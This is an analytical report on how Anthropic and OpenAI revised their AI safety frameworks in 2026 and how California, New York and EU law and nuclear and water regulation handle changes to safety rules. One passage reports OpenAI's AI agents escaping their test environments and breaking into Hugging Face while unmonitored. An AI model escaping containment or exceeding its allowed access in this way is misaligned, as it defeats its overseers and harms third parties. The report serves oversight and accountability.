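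Anthropic retired the whole goal 18 days after its deadline. Anthropic (2026) said it had met several parts, including keeping the Constitution public and using interpretability (methods for examining a model's internal workings) in its safety assessments. It had also tried a systematic check of its training data, but stopped running it routinely because it found nothing that existing reviews had missed. That sounds like learning, although the check may have found nothing because it was poorly designed. Anthropic also admitted, without giving a reason, that it hadn't tested its safety arguments as extensively as it had intended, so "partly missed" would have been a more informative label than "retired".

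The retirement left the Roadmap with no dated goal for alignment, the work of making sure that models don't cause harm on their own initiative. Alignment is one of four areas for which Anthropic said the Roadmap would set out concrete plans. The company said it needed time to reflect on which goals were most effective, but set no date for choosing new ones. It still plans to keep updating the Constitution, and has a goal, due on 1 January 2027, to monitor its internal development much more closely, including for harmful behaviour by AI systems.

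Anthropic's archive makes changed goals much easier to judge than some of the changes in the October 2024 RSP were to find. But the archive can't force Anthropic to restore a goal, and the longest delay so far affected a project that the company had called a moonshot.

### Amodei's reply to Calvin

The argument over version 3.0 resumed in October 2026, when the policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed nine of Anthropic's actions from the past year that he thought conflicted with its concern about safety. The list, set out in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), included computing deals worth $500 billion, the loss of the unilateral commitments in the RSP, and a separate compliance framework that, according to Calvin, had no binding rules for models used inside the company.

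Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied publicly and at length. He accepted that Anthropic could have handled three of the nine better, but by Mowshowitz's account he defended the changes to the RSP and the compliance framework as necessary for flexibility. He argued that a company at the frontier can do far more to raise the industry's standards. He also listed safety decisions that had cost Anthropic money, including its support for California's AI law and its strict filters against biological weapons. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), he added that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model for four months and turned away companies under Chinese control.

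Amodei's list is decent evidence that Anthropic will make sacrifices for safety. It is weaker evidence that the company will keep a promise once doing so becomes burdensome, because most of the items were decisions Anthropic made at the time, not promises it had made earlier. The biological filters are an exception, because Anthropic developed them to comply with the ASL-3 standard. So one of Amodei's best examples came from the kind of binding requirement that version 3.0 largely abandoned.

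A month later, in November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. In February, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, had explained the rewrite by saying that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop training models. Mowshowitz had promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. Six weeks may be too short to count, especially since smaller-scale research continued. The delay fits Karnofsky's statement in February that pausing alone might sometimes be right but that Anthropic shouldn't commit to it in advance. Amodei presented the delay as voluntary, so Anthropic can also decide when it ends.

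## What happened when models reached the thresholds in 2026?

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have used a revision to avoid a duty when its models reached a threshold in 2026. Anthropic made its threshold for automated AI research harder to meet in July, but disclosed in November that it had met the threshold anyway. OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, then released Astra while the old text was still in force. But these tests were easier than they look, because meeting its threshold no longer required Anthropic to pause, and OpenAI's framework let the company decide which safeguards were enough to resume development after a halt.

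### Three wordings of one threshold

Anthropic intends its threshold for automated AI research to mark the point at which AI starts to speed up its own development dramatically. In February, version 3.0 of the RSP set this threshold at a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year".

In April, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) replaced that phrase with two ways to cross the threshold. The first is that Anthropic's models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the policy defines as within a factor of five. The second is "dramatic acceleration", which means that Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as it would expect without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for much of the doubling, so that the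 trend could lead to even faster progress.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two normal years of progress in one, as it did in the October 2024 policy. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings a ninefold gain, so a lab has doubled its rate when it makes an 81-fold gain in one year, not an 18-fold one.

In July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) added a second comparison. Progress must now also be twice the fastest rate that Anthropic sustained, over at least three model generations, before AI contributed much to its research. The trend must also seem likely to lead to greater acceleration, whereas in April the policy required only that it could.

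Any facts that satisfy the July wording also satisfy the April wording, but the reverse isn't true. The July revision therefore loosened Anthropic's commitments, because it could delay the company's duties but not bring them forward.

The April revision is harder to classify. Anthropic called it a clarification, because some readers could have taken the February phrase to mean doubling researchers' productivity rather than the rate of progress, but it also acknowledged "some substantive changes" in the changelog. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's staff said in informal polls in October that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. If the threshold referred to productivity, Anthropic would almost certainly have crossed it by then. METR, which had spent 11 weeks examining the company's data, put the rate of progress at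 only about twice its earlier level. But the February phrase did refer to progress, as did a similar threshold in the October 2024 policy, so Anthropic's reading was the more natural one.

Anthropic's February rewrite, version 3.0, had also dropped a lower threshold. Under the old policy, once a model could replace an entry-level researcher, the company had to publish a case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing the wrong goals. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed this threshold, but that this was increasingly hard to rule out and that it had to rely on more subjective judgements than it liked. Dropping the threshold looks like the best candidate for an escape from a commitment, but Anthropic gained little from it, because it had already promised similar reports for any model clearly stronger than Opus 4.5 and had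 published one for Opus 4.6 on 10 February.

### Why steady progress doesn't count

The July changelog settled a case that the April wording left open. Suppose a lab's models have improved by 10 points a year on some index for several years. New ideas are getting harder to find, so without help from AI the models would improve by only 5 points this year. With that help, they improve by 10 again.

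The lab has doubled its rate of progress under the April wording, because 10 is twice 5, but not under the July wording, because 10 is no better than its previous record. Anthropic said it would not consider the threshold crossed if progress were steady or slowing, even if AI made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. It reasoned that AI might keep offsetting the slowdown, which would continue the trend rather than accelerate it.

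This is a reasonable way to define runaway self-improvement. It also brings back February's baseline of historical progress, under which a lab that only kept up its old pace would probably not have qualified. A company can also measure its own past rate of progress more easily than it can estimate how fast it would have moved without AI.

The ruling is harder to defend given what the threshold triggers. Several of the measures Anthropic attached to it, such as logging all critical development work and testing models for bad behaviour, address the danger of relying on AI to do research. In the example, AI produces half of the year's progress, so the lab relies on it heavily even though progress isn't accelerating. Anthropic wrote in all three versions that earlier thresholds with lighter duties might be sensible, but it hasn't added one based on AI's share of the work, which would cover this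 case.

### Did the revisions delay the crossing?

The July wording took effect on 8 July. Anthropic's next Risk Report, published in August, covered its models as of 15 July and concluded that AI had accelerated its progress by less than a factor of two. The timing is awkward for Anthropic, especially because the estimate was so close to two. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

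METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models hadn't. Ajeya Cotra of METR disagreed. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes her as saying that, on her reading of the policy and of METR's wider findings, Anthropic had already crossed it.

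The second comparison that Anthropic added in July probably made no difference to this dispute. It matters only if progress without AI would have fallen below its earlier best, as in the example of the steady lab. Anthropic seems to have been in the opposite position, because it believed that factors other than AI had sped up its work in 2025. If those factors alone would have raised its rate to 1.3 times the old one, a total of 1.97 times the old rate would be only about 1.5 times the rate without AI. Anthropic would then have fallen short of the threshold under the April wording too.

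METR's estimates for October lead to a similar result. Its team mostly thought that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or three times as fast wouldn't have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase. If the old rate is 1 and the new rate is 2, AI contributes 0.8 and the rate without AI is 1.2. Anthropic would then be improving its models about 1.7 times as fast as it would without AI (2 ÷ 1.2), which is short of a doubling. If the new rate is 3 and AI's share of the increase is the same, the ratio rises to about 2.1, which is more than a doubling. These calculations are rough and rest on subjective estimates, but they show why informed people could disagree.

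Zinner traced how Anthropic's position changed through its filings to go public. On 26 October the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

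The April revision made this possible by adding the words "observe or expect". In February, Anthropic had tied the threshold to what "a model could" do, so a forecast about models that don't exist yet would probably not have been enough. If anything, the revision caused the threshold to be crossed sooner.

| Wording | Steady progress, half of it due to AI | Anthropic's models on 15 July | Anthropic's expectations on 10 November |
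|---|---|---|---|
| February (3.0) | Probably not crossed | Borderline, and hard to judge because the baseline starts in 2018 | Probably not crossed |
| April (3.1) | Crossed | Probably not on observed progress, but arguable on expected progress | Crossed |
| July (3.4) | Not crossed | The same as in April, unless further acceleration was possible but not likely | Crossed, by Anthropic's own determination |

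The July revision therefore delayed the crossing by at most about four months, and probably not at all. The reason Anthropic gave in August for not having crossed, a speed-up of less than twofold, would have applied equally under the April text.

Anthropic had more freedom in deciding when to apply the word "expect". In August it already thought it plausible that it had doubled its pace. If it also expected its next models to continue the acceleration, it could have declared the threshold crossed then under the existing policy. Outsiders can't tell whether it did from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted the forecasts for future models, among other evidence. Any delay between August and November therefore probably came from how Anthropic interpreted the policy, which it doesn't have to record in its changelog.

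### What Anthropic had to do next

Crossing the threshold didn't oblige Anthropic to stop training or releasing anything. Under the policy it abandoned in February, it would have had to hold back a dangerous model until it had adequate safeguards. Anthropic had already removed the consequence it would have had most reason to avoid, so the November announcement is weak evidence of how it would treat a more burdensome threshold.

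A set of plans remains, some of which Anthropic had already carried out. By its own account, it had finished its unconventional security projects in September. One of them produced a system that checks whether a model's output came from a particular set of weights, which would make it harder for an attacker to tamper with a model unnoticed. In May, Anthropic had doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, but in October, after building prototypes, it said it would soon run some models in isolated environments. It had also met its goal for finding jailbreaks.

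Two other plans were in a worse state. Anthropic must log all its critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour, but its Roadmap goal for this isn't due until 1 January 2027. It must also carry out systematic alignment assessments, but it had retired the Roadmap goal that covered them 22 days before the filing. Anthropic still does these assessments and publishes results in system cards, the safety documents that accompany its new models. But according to a footnote in the RSP, the list of plans only summarises commitments made elsewhere. Anthropic can therefore weaken what a threshold requires by editing the Roadmap, without a board vote.

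The crossing should also make external review of heavily redacted Risk Reports compulsory, though even this is uncertain, because the requirement applies only to reports that cover a "highly capable" model, meaning one that has itself crossed the threshold. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before the filing, concluded that this model hadn't crossed it, but called that assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that the filing and the system card can both be right, since the system card is about a single model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading. If so, Anthropic has crossed the threshold but doesn't yet have a model that meets the definition.

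Anthropic's promise to delay development when it has a clear lead could cover an expected threshold crossing, because it also applies if the company "will imminently develop" a highly capable model. But Anthropic would also need clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, which is much harder to get.

Anthropic said in the filing that it was still evaluating the implications. Its next Risk Report, due by February 2027, must discuss whether the company has crossed the threshold and, where relevant, whether it meets its own recommendations for the whole industry. These include protecting model weights against well-resourced states and preventing even the chief executive from misusing the models. Anthropic doesn't have to meet those standards, but it should have to disclose how far short of them it falls.

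### Other changes to the RSP since April

Anthropic made several other changes while it was adjusting this threshold, and they went in both directions.

| Version | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2, 29 April | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request external reviews and approve the reviewers, and requires regular briefings for it | Tightening |
| 3.3, 26 May | Redefines the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons | Mixed |
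| | Limits extra reports on internal models to risks from misalignment and automated research | Slight loosening |
| 3.4, 8 July | Requires Anthropic to share unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance | Loosening |
| | Lets a Risk Report describe the situation up to 30 days before publication | Slight loosening |
| | Requires Anthropic to disclose when it has redacted something | Tightening |
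| | Clarifies that different reviewers can each examine part of a report | Neutral |

Version 3.2 was the most useful, because it let the trustees, who are separate from management, start an external review even when no model had crossed a threshold. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trustees hadn't used this power for the August report. METR reviewed part of that report anyway, with Anthropic's cooperation.

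Version 3.3 lowered the level of harm required to meet the weapons threshold but raised the level of ability. Before May, the threshold covered models that could significantly help an expert-backed team make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. It now covers weapons about as destructive as COVID-19 or worse, but only if the model can replace one of the few hundred leading specialists that a team would otherwise have to recruit. As a result, it no longer covers a model that greatly speeds up a team's work on a weapon ten times worse than COVID-19 if the team still needs a specialist. Anthropic explained that the change better tracked the threat, but didn't mention this trade-off.

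Anthropic cited its growth and the sensitivity of the material as reasons for sharing unredacted reports with fewer employees. The concern is fair, since a leak could help competitors or attackers, but the policy also relies on employees to object if the public version leaves out something important, and fewer of them can now do that. Anthropic also slightly loosened its internal review requirement. In February, "separate internal reviewers" had to criticise each Risk Report, but now Anthropic only has to solicit comprehensive internal feedback. The changelog for version 3.1 mentions a change in how Anthropic uses such feedback, but the announcement on its website listed only two updates and some edits for style and clarity.

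### OpenAI and Astra

OpenAI faced a more demanding rule. *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) describes the two ways a model can reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. The model can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on difficult targets when given only a general goal. None of OpenAI's earlier models had gone beyond the High level.

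OpenAI had just had reason to doubt its ability to contain such models. Over three weeks, its AI agents escaped from their test environments at least three times, and once broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had deliberately lowered its safeguards for these tests. It also wasn't monitoring the model that broke in. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

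On 7 August OpenAI said that it "cannot rule out" that Astra was Critical. It isolated the test environments, restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, strengthened the protection of its weights and began monitoring every run in which the model acted as an agent. It also stopped any work on Astra that didn't meet these controls.

Eleven days later, OpenAI announced the rewrite of its framework along with a new monitoring system. Constantin reports that the system examines the model's internal activity as it generates each token (a word or part of a word) and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. It increases the computing power needed by about 20%. OpenAI required it for reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, on any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, its strongest model before Astra. It also paused about two weeks of such training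 and put its largest training run on hold.

On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical, and then released it. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a new framework, so the April 2025 text governed both decisions. Its revision clause would have let it raise the Critical threshold during the two weeks after it announced the rewrite, but it applied the old definition and found that Astra met it. This is strong evidence against the suspicion that OpenAI planned the rewrite to avoid that finding.

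It's less clear whether OpenAI did everything the old text required. The duty to halt development at the Critical level lasted only until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards, and the framework didn't say what those were. OpenAI introduced controls while it was still unsure whether Astra was Critical, let work that met them continue, and only then decided that it was. It could then argue that it had already specified the safeguards, and that the duty to halt therefore ended as soon as it began.

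This is partly how the rule should work. A halt gives a developer a reason to build safeguards, and OpenAI shouldn't be punished for starting early. It also did more than it had to on 7 August, since it hadn't yet found that Astra was over the threshold. But a halt that lasts until the developer has specified its own safeguards is only as strict as the safeguards the developer chooses.

This is worse because OpenAI still hasn't rewritten the framework to state what a Critical model requires. Outsiders therefore have no written standard to compare with what OpenAI did for Astra, and when OpenAI does write one, it will be tempted to make it match what it has already done. OpenAI has also only announced the monitoring requirement. Until that requirement is in the framework, OpenAI could relax it without a revision.

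### What outsiders could check

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| First warning | 2 November, in a filing for investors | 7 August, in a public post |
| Declared crossing | 10 November, 8 days later | 1 September, 25 days later |
| Basis | Expected progress | A finding about Astra itself |
| Changes to the text | April and July, before the crossing | Announced on 18 August, but apparently still unpublished |
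| Main consequence | Safety plans, and probably an external review | A halt until OpenAI specified safeguards |
| Outside scrutiny | METR examined data and interviewed staff | Government agencies and safety groups were due to help test Astra |

OpenAI handled the announcement better. More than three weeks before it reached a conclusion, it told the public that it might be close to a threshold. Anthropic disclosed its crossing in an amended prospectus, and Zinner found no separate announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page. The RSP didn't require one, because it leaves the discussion of thresholds to Risk Reports. Investors therefore learned about the crossing sooner than the policy required, but an employee or legislator who relied on Anthropic's safety pages would have missed it.

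Anthropic, on the other hand, gave outsiders a definition they could debate in detail, and gave METR enough information to challenge it. METR had access to benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data and researchers who could explain them. It didn't ask to use the unreleased models itself. OpenAI's outside testers were to work with the model directly, which is better for finding out what it can do but won't necessarily reveal how the company decided its safeguards were good enough.

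METR's involvement has already had some effect. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported the claim in its February report that the risk was very low. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. By May, METR expected the company to change the public report. It is less clear whether METR also prompted the November determination. Anthropic made it five days after METR published, but had warned investors three days before METR published.

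The public still had to take much of this on trust. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, conceded that the redactions would make METR's findings harder for outsiders to verify, according to Brinsa. He defended them by saying that the missing details had commercial value and might help rivals speed up their research. That is a serious reason, because publishing details that speed up AI research could increase the risks from AI. But McCandlish's job also includes interpreting the threshold and proposing changes to it, so he both defends the redactions and helps decide what the redacted evidence means.

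Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes a partial remedy. The company plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams. They could then check the forecasts behind a decision like the one in November while the company was still making it. Unless Anthropic also lets them publish more than METR could, everyone else will still have to rely on the evaluators' word.

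## How do laws and other regulated industries control changes to a firm's own safety rules?

No official in California, New York or the European Union can veto a change to an AI developer's safety framework. California and the EU make developers review their frameworks and explain their changes, and New York will do the same from 1 January 2027, but all three use the same procedure whether a change loosens or tightens the framework. Some older regimes treat the two differently. An American nuclear plant can strengthen its emergency plan without permission but needs approval to weaken it. Regulators can weaken a factory's water permit only on listed grounds, and countries have agreed to adjust their climate pledges with the aim of raising them. The nuclear rule is the strictest of these, but it relies on a regulator and on measurements that AI doesn't yet have.

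### California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its framework rules apply to developers that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year and have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, these developers must publish a framework covering ten topics and comply with it. One topic is how they update the framework, "including any criteria that trigger updates". A developer with no such criteria could apparently meet this requirement by describing only its update process.

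California's SB 53 requires developers to review their frameworks at least once a year. If they make a "material modification", they must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The law doesn't define a material modification (DLA Piper, 2025), which could matter because developers and their critics may disagree about how significant a change is. Anthropic, for instance, called its May 2025 change to the rule on insider threats minor, and its critics disagreed. Under SB 53, the developer would make that judgement first, and a court would examine it only if the state's Attorney General sued.

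Nobody else can sue under these provisions, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and summaries of risks from models used internally, but it has no authority over changes to frameworks.

SB 53 has made it more expensive for developers to break their safety frameworks, but not much harder to revise them. A developer that misses a testing deadline may have to pay a penalty, but if it moves the deadline beforehand, it has to at most explain the change publicly within 30 days. The law therefore gives developers a new reason to revise a rule shortly before it would constrain them, and to write vague rules that are hard to break.

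SB 53's ban on misleading statements may be a better control. It prohibits a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Suppose a developer says it dropped a test because the results were unreliable, but its internal messages show the real reason was that its next model was going to fail. Giving that false reason could be unlawful even though the revision was lawful. The employees who manage these risks would be the most likely to know, and SB 53 protects them if they report a violation to the Attorney General.

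Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that the state lets companies design their own practices, and checks their claims about those practices, because AI changes so quickly that detailed rules might soon be wrong. They note that California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed a framework must be. That decision will affect revisions too, because a developer with a vague framework can change its behaviour without changing the text.

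California sued OpenAI in mid-November 2026, though apparently not over a revision to its safety rules. Attorney General Rob Bonta had announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face break-in in August and served the company with a subpoena in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He claims that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to the department's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that he also accused the company of making deceptive claims about safety.

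SB 53 may be of limited use in such a case. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover the break-in. Unless a model deceives its own developer, an event counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. A developer can still owe a penalty for failing to follow its own framework, and a court would presumably apply the version in force at the time, so revising it afterwards wouldn't help.

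### The European Union

The EU's AI Act imposes obligations on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. Developers can meet these obligations by following the Act's Code of Practice, though Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that they can also show compliance by other means. The Code requires more of developers when they revise their safety frameworks than SB 53 does.

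The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code requires each signatory to assess its framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework, or its adherence to it, has been or will be materially undermined. Such grounds include a safeguard becoming less effective, a model with materially different abilities, and a serious incident or near miss, even one involving another company's similar model. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face might therefore have obliged other signatories to reassess their frameworks.

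The assessment must cover whether the framework suits the models the company expects to have over the next 12 months. It must also list every departure from the framework since the last assessment, with reasons. Signatories must log every update, material or not, with the version number, the date, and how and why they changed the text. They must send the unredacted text to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, within five business days of confirming it.

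Updates don't need the AI Office's approval, but the Code limits what they can change. The framework must remain "at least state-of-the-art". A signatory must also justify its criteria for acceptable risk, include a safety margin, and proceed with a model only if the risks meet those criteria. An amendment that failed these tests would breach the Code even if its changelog was thorough. For the main dangers, the signatory must also define at least one level of risk that its model hasn't reached. This resembles Anthropic's promise to plan one level ahead, which it dropped in March 2025.

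Signatories must also estimate when one of their models will pass the highest level they have reached. This could help the AI Office judge a late revision. If a company forecast in January that it would reach a new level in September, then raised the threshold for that level in August, officials would have the forecast and both versions of the framework. They would know what to ask the company, but they still couldn't be sure of its motive, since it might have found a flaw in the old threshold while preparing for the new level.

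Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to request information, demand access to models and order recalls. It can't veto an amendment, but it can act against a model that the amendment allowed the developer to release. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have publicly penalised a company for a revision. The public may see less of a framework than the AI Office does. In METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which draws mainly on the Code, the invented developer publishes only summaries of its framework, and only where necessary.

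### New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the original in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The amended act copies California's rules on revisions almost word for word, including the annual review and the 30-day deadline for publishing a justification. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* had the same wording in October.

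New York's law differs only slightly from California's, but the differences could make revisions easier to police. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. New York's maximum penalty rises to $3 million after a first violation. A new office in the state's financial regulator can also make rules, and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) specifically allows it to consider requiring developers to submit their frameworks.

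The office still can't reject a framework. A developer does need the office's agreement on its schedule for submitting summaries of internal risks, so legislators did consider giving the office a say over some of a developer's decisions. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement to operate in the state, covering matters such as ownership and contact details. This requirement is a little like a licence, except that the office doesn't have to judge whether the company is safe.

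New York's RAISE Act is not yet in force, but on 17 November the state's Attorney General announced a unit to enforce it (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois has also passed a law on transparency and safety frameworks, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

| | California | European Union (Code signatories) | New York, from 2027 |
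|---|---|---|---|
| Review due | Every year | Every 12 months, or sooner if something undermines the framework | Every year |
| Reasons for a change | Within 30 days, if the change is material | In the changelog, for every update | Within 30 days, if the change is material |
| What officials receive | No separate copy | The unredacted text within five business days | No separate copy, unless the new office requires one |
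| Who can refuse a loosening | Nobody | Nobody directly, but the Commission can act against the model | Nobody |

### When a company has two frameworks

Anthropic keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy separate from the framework it uses for legal compliance, and OpenAI has a similar pair of documents. SB 53's duties apply to a developer's "frontier AI framework". If that term refers to the compliance document, the most natural reading of the law is that the developer can weaken its other safety document without giving the state or the public a reason.

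| What the developer does | To a promise in the compliance framework | To a promise only in the voluntary framework |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks it | May owe up to $1 million | Owes no penalty for the breach itself |
| Weakens it | Must publish the change and a justification if it is material | Must do only what its own revision clause requires |
| Misleads the public about it | May owe a penalty | May owe a penalty if the statement concerns catastrophic risk |

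The law in the last row gives voluntary promises some legal force. A company that advertised a safeguard it had secretly abandoned could be liable no matter which document contained the promise. California might also argue that a voluntary policy is part of the legal framework, because SB 53 defines a framework by its function, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks. The developer would reply that it had designated a different document as its framework. No court seems to have decided this question.

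Companies have a decent argument for keeping two documents, one legally binding and one voluntary. If every ambitious goal carried a possible fine, lawyers would advise the company to promise less. A voluntary policy lets it aim higher and admit when it falls short. But the company then gets public credit for its stricter promises, such as OpenAI's promise to halt at the Critical level, while the law holds it only to the others.

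A possible compromise, used in METR's example, is to put everything in one document and mark whether each passage comes from the EU Code, SB 53 or neither. Readers can then tell which promises are backed by law. The developer would still have to decide whether to accept legal liability for the rest.

### Nuclear emergency plans

Every American nuclear power plant has an emergency plan that includes procedures for classifying an accident, warning the public and recommending an evacuation. Under a federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.54(q), the operator can change the plan without approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) only if it performs and keeps an analysis showing that the change doesn't reduce the plan's effectiveness. The changed plan must also still meet the NRC's standards.

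A change reduces effectiveness if it makes the operator less capable of performing an emergency planning function. The wording refers to a single function, so better sirens wouldn't seem to make up for slower staff. To make such a change, the operator must apply for a licence amendment, give its reasons, and wait for approval. A plant would generally have to do this to give its extra emergency staff 60 minutes to arrive instead of 30.

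The operator must report any change it makes without the NRC's prior approval within 30 days after the change takes effect, and must include a summary of its analysis. California's SB 53 gives AI developers the same 30 days. But the NRC allows reporting afterward only for changes the operator has found harmless, while SB 53 allows it even when a developer removes a major safeguard.

The nuclear rules also have a faster route and an emergency exception. A neighbouring rule covers quality assurance programmes, the procedures that make sure work and equipment meet the required standard. An operator needs approval to reduce its commitments in these programmes, but it can treat the change as accepted if the NRC hasn't replied within 60 days. In an emergency, a plant can depart from its licence with a senior licensed operator's approval if the public needs immediate protection and no permitted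 action would obviously protect people equally well. This lets staff respond to a danger the rules didn't foresee without permanently changing them.

Before 2012, the NRC's main rule barred operators from decreasing a plan's effectiveness but didn't define what that meant, and operators and NRC staff interpreted it inconsistently. The NRC then added the present definition and published guidance with examples. It took decades to define what weakens an evacuation plan, so defining what weakens an AI safeguard may take some time too.

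Nuclear plants can still cut back their emergency plans if the NRC approves. The Vermont Yankee plant shut down in December 2014, and its owner asked to drop most of its preparations for an emergency beyond the site. The NRC agreed, but the change took effect only in April 2016. By then, the spent fuel had cooled enough that if it lost all cooling, staff would have at least ten hours to act before it became hot enough to ignite. The change saved the owner money, and the NRC could check the owner's justification against a physical calculation.

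It's harder to tell how much harm the rule has prevented. No American plant has had an accident on the scale of Three Mile Island since the NRC adopted its modern emergency planning rules in 1980, so the evidence comes mostly from inspections and exercises. The rule may change, because the president ordered the NRC in May 2025 to overhaul its regulations.

### Water permits

Under the Clean Water Act, a factory or sewage plant needs a permit that limits what it can discharge. Congress added section 402(o) in 1987 to stop these limits from getting weaker when regulators renewed or changed a permit. Lawyers call this an anti-backsliding rule. The main grounds for an exception are:

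- The facility has changed materially and substantially since it got the permit.
- New information would have justified a weaker limit at the time.
- The regulator made a technical or legal mistake when it set certain kinds of limit.
- Events outside the permit holder's control make a weaker limit necessary, and no remedy is reasonably available.
- The permit holder installed the required equipment and ran it properly, but still couldn't meet the limit.

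Other provisions allow some variances. Even when an exception applies, the new limit can't be less strict than the current national minimum for that kind of discharge or cause the water to violate its quality standard.

Two of these grounds bear closely on AI frameworks. One is new information, which does not include "revised regulations, guidance, or test methods", so a factory can't get a weaker limit just because the way of measuring the pollutant has changed. A similar rule for AI would stop a developer from switching to an easier test and then using the result to justify weaker safeguards. But it would probably be too strict, because AI tests are so poor that a better one is often the most valuable new information a developer has.

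The last ground for relaxing a limit is that it proved impossible to meet. A permit holder must first build and run the equipment, and can then get a limit that reflects what it achieved. Under a similar rule, Anthropic could not have dropped its strictest security requirements in February 2026 just on the grounds that nobody could yet meet them. It would have had to try to meet them first, and could then have relaxed them only to the level it reached.

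Outsiders can sue to enforce water permits, which they can't do under the American AI laws. In 1996 a federal appeals court let an environmental group sue the oil company Unocal over a refinery's permit limits on selenium, a toxic element. A state board had agreed to give the company more time to meet the limits, but the court held that this agreement hadn't formally changed the permit. The group's lawsuit mattered because the regulator had been willing to relax the limits.

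American waters have become cleaner, but the anti-backsliding rule may have contributed little to this. Keiser and Shapiro (2019) found that the share of waters safe for fishing rose by 12 percentage points between 1972 and 2001. Part of this improvement came from federal grants to sewage plants, and much of it predated section 402(o). The rule also gives companies more reason to fight strict limits at the start, because they can't easily get them relaxed later. Under a similar rule, AI developers could simply set weak limits at the start, because they write the first version themselves.

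### Climate pledges

The Paris Agreement of 2015 is in some ways the closest comparison, because countries write their own climate pledges just as AI developers write their own safety frameworks. Under Article 4.11, a country may adjust its pledge at any time "with a view to enhancing its level of ambition". Under Article 4.3, each new pledge will go further than the last. No international body approves pledges, and the committee that oversees compliance can't punish anyone.

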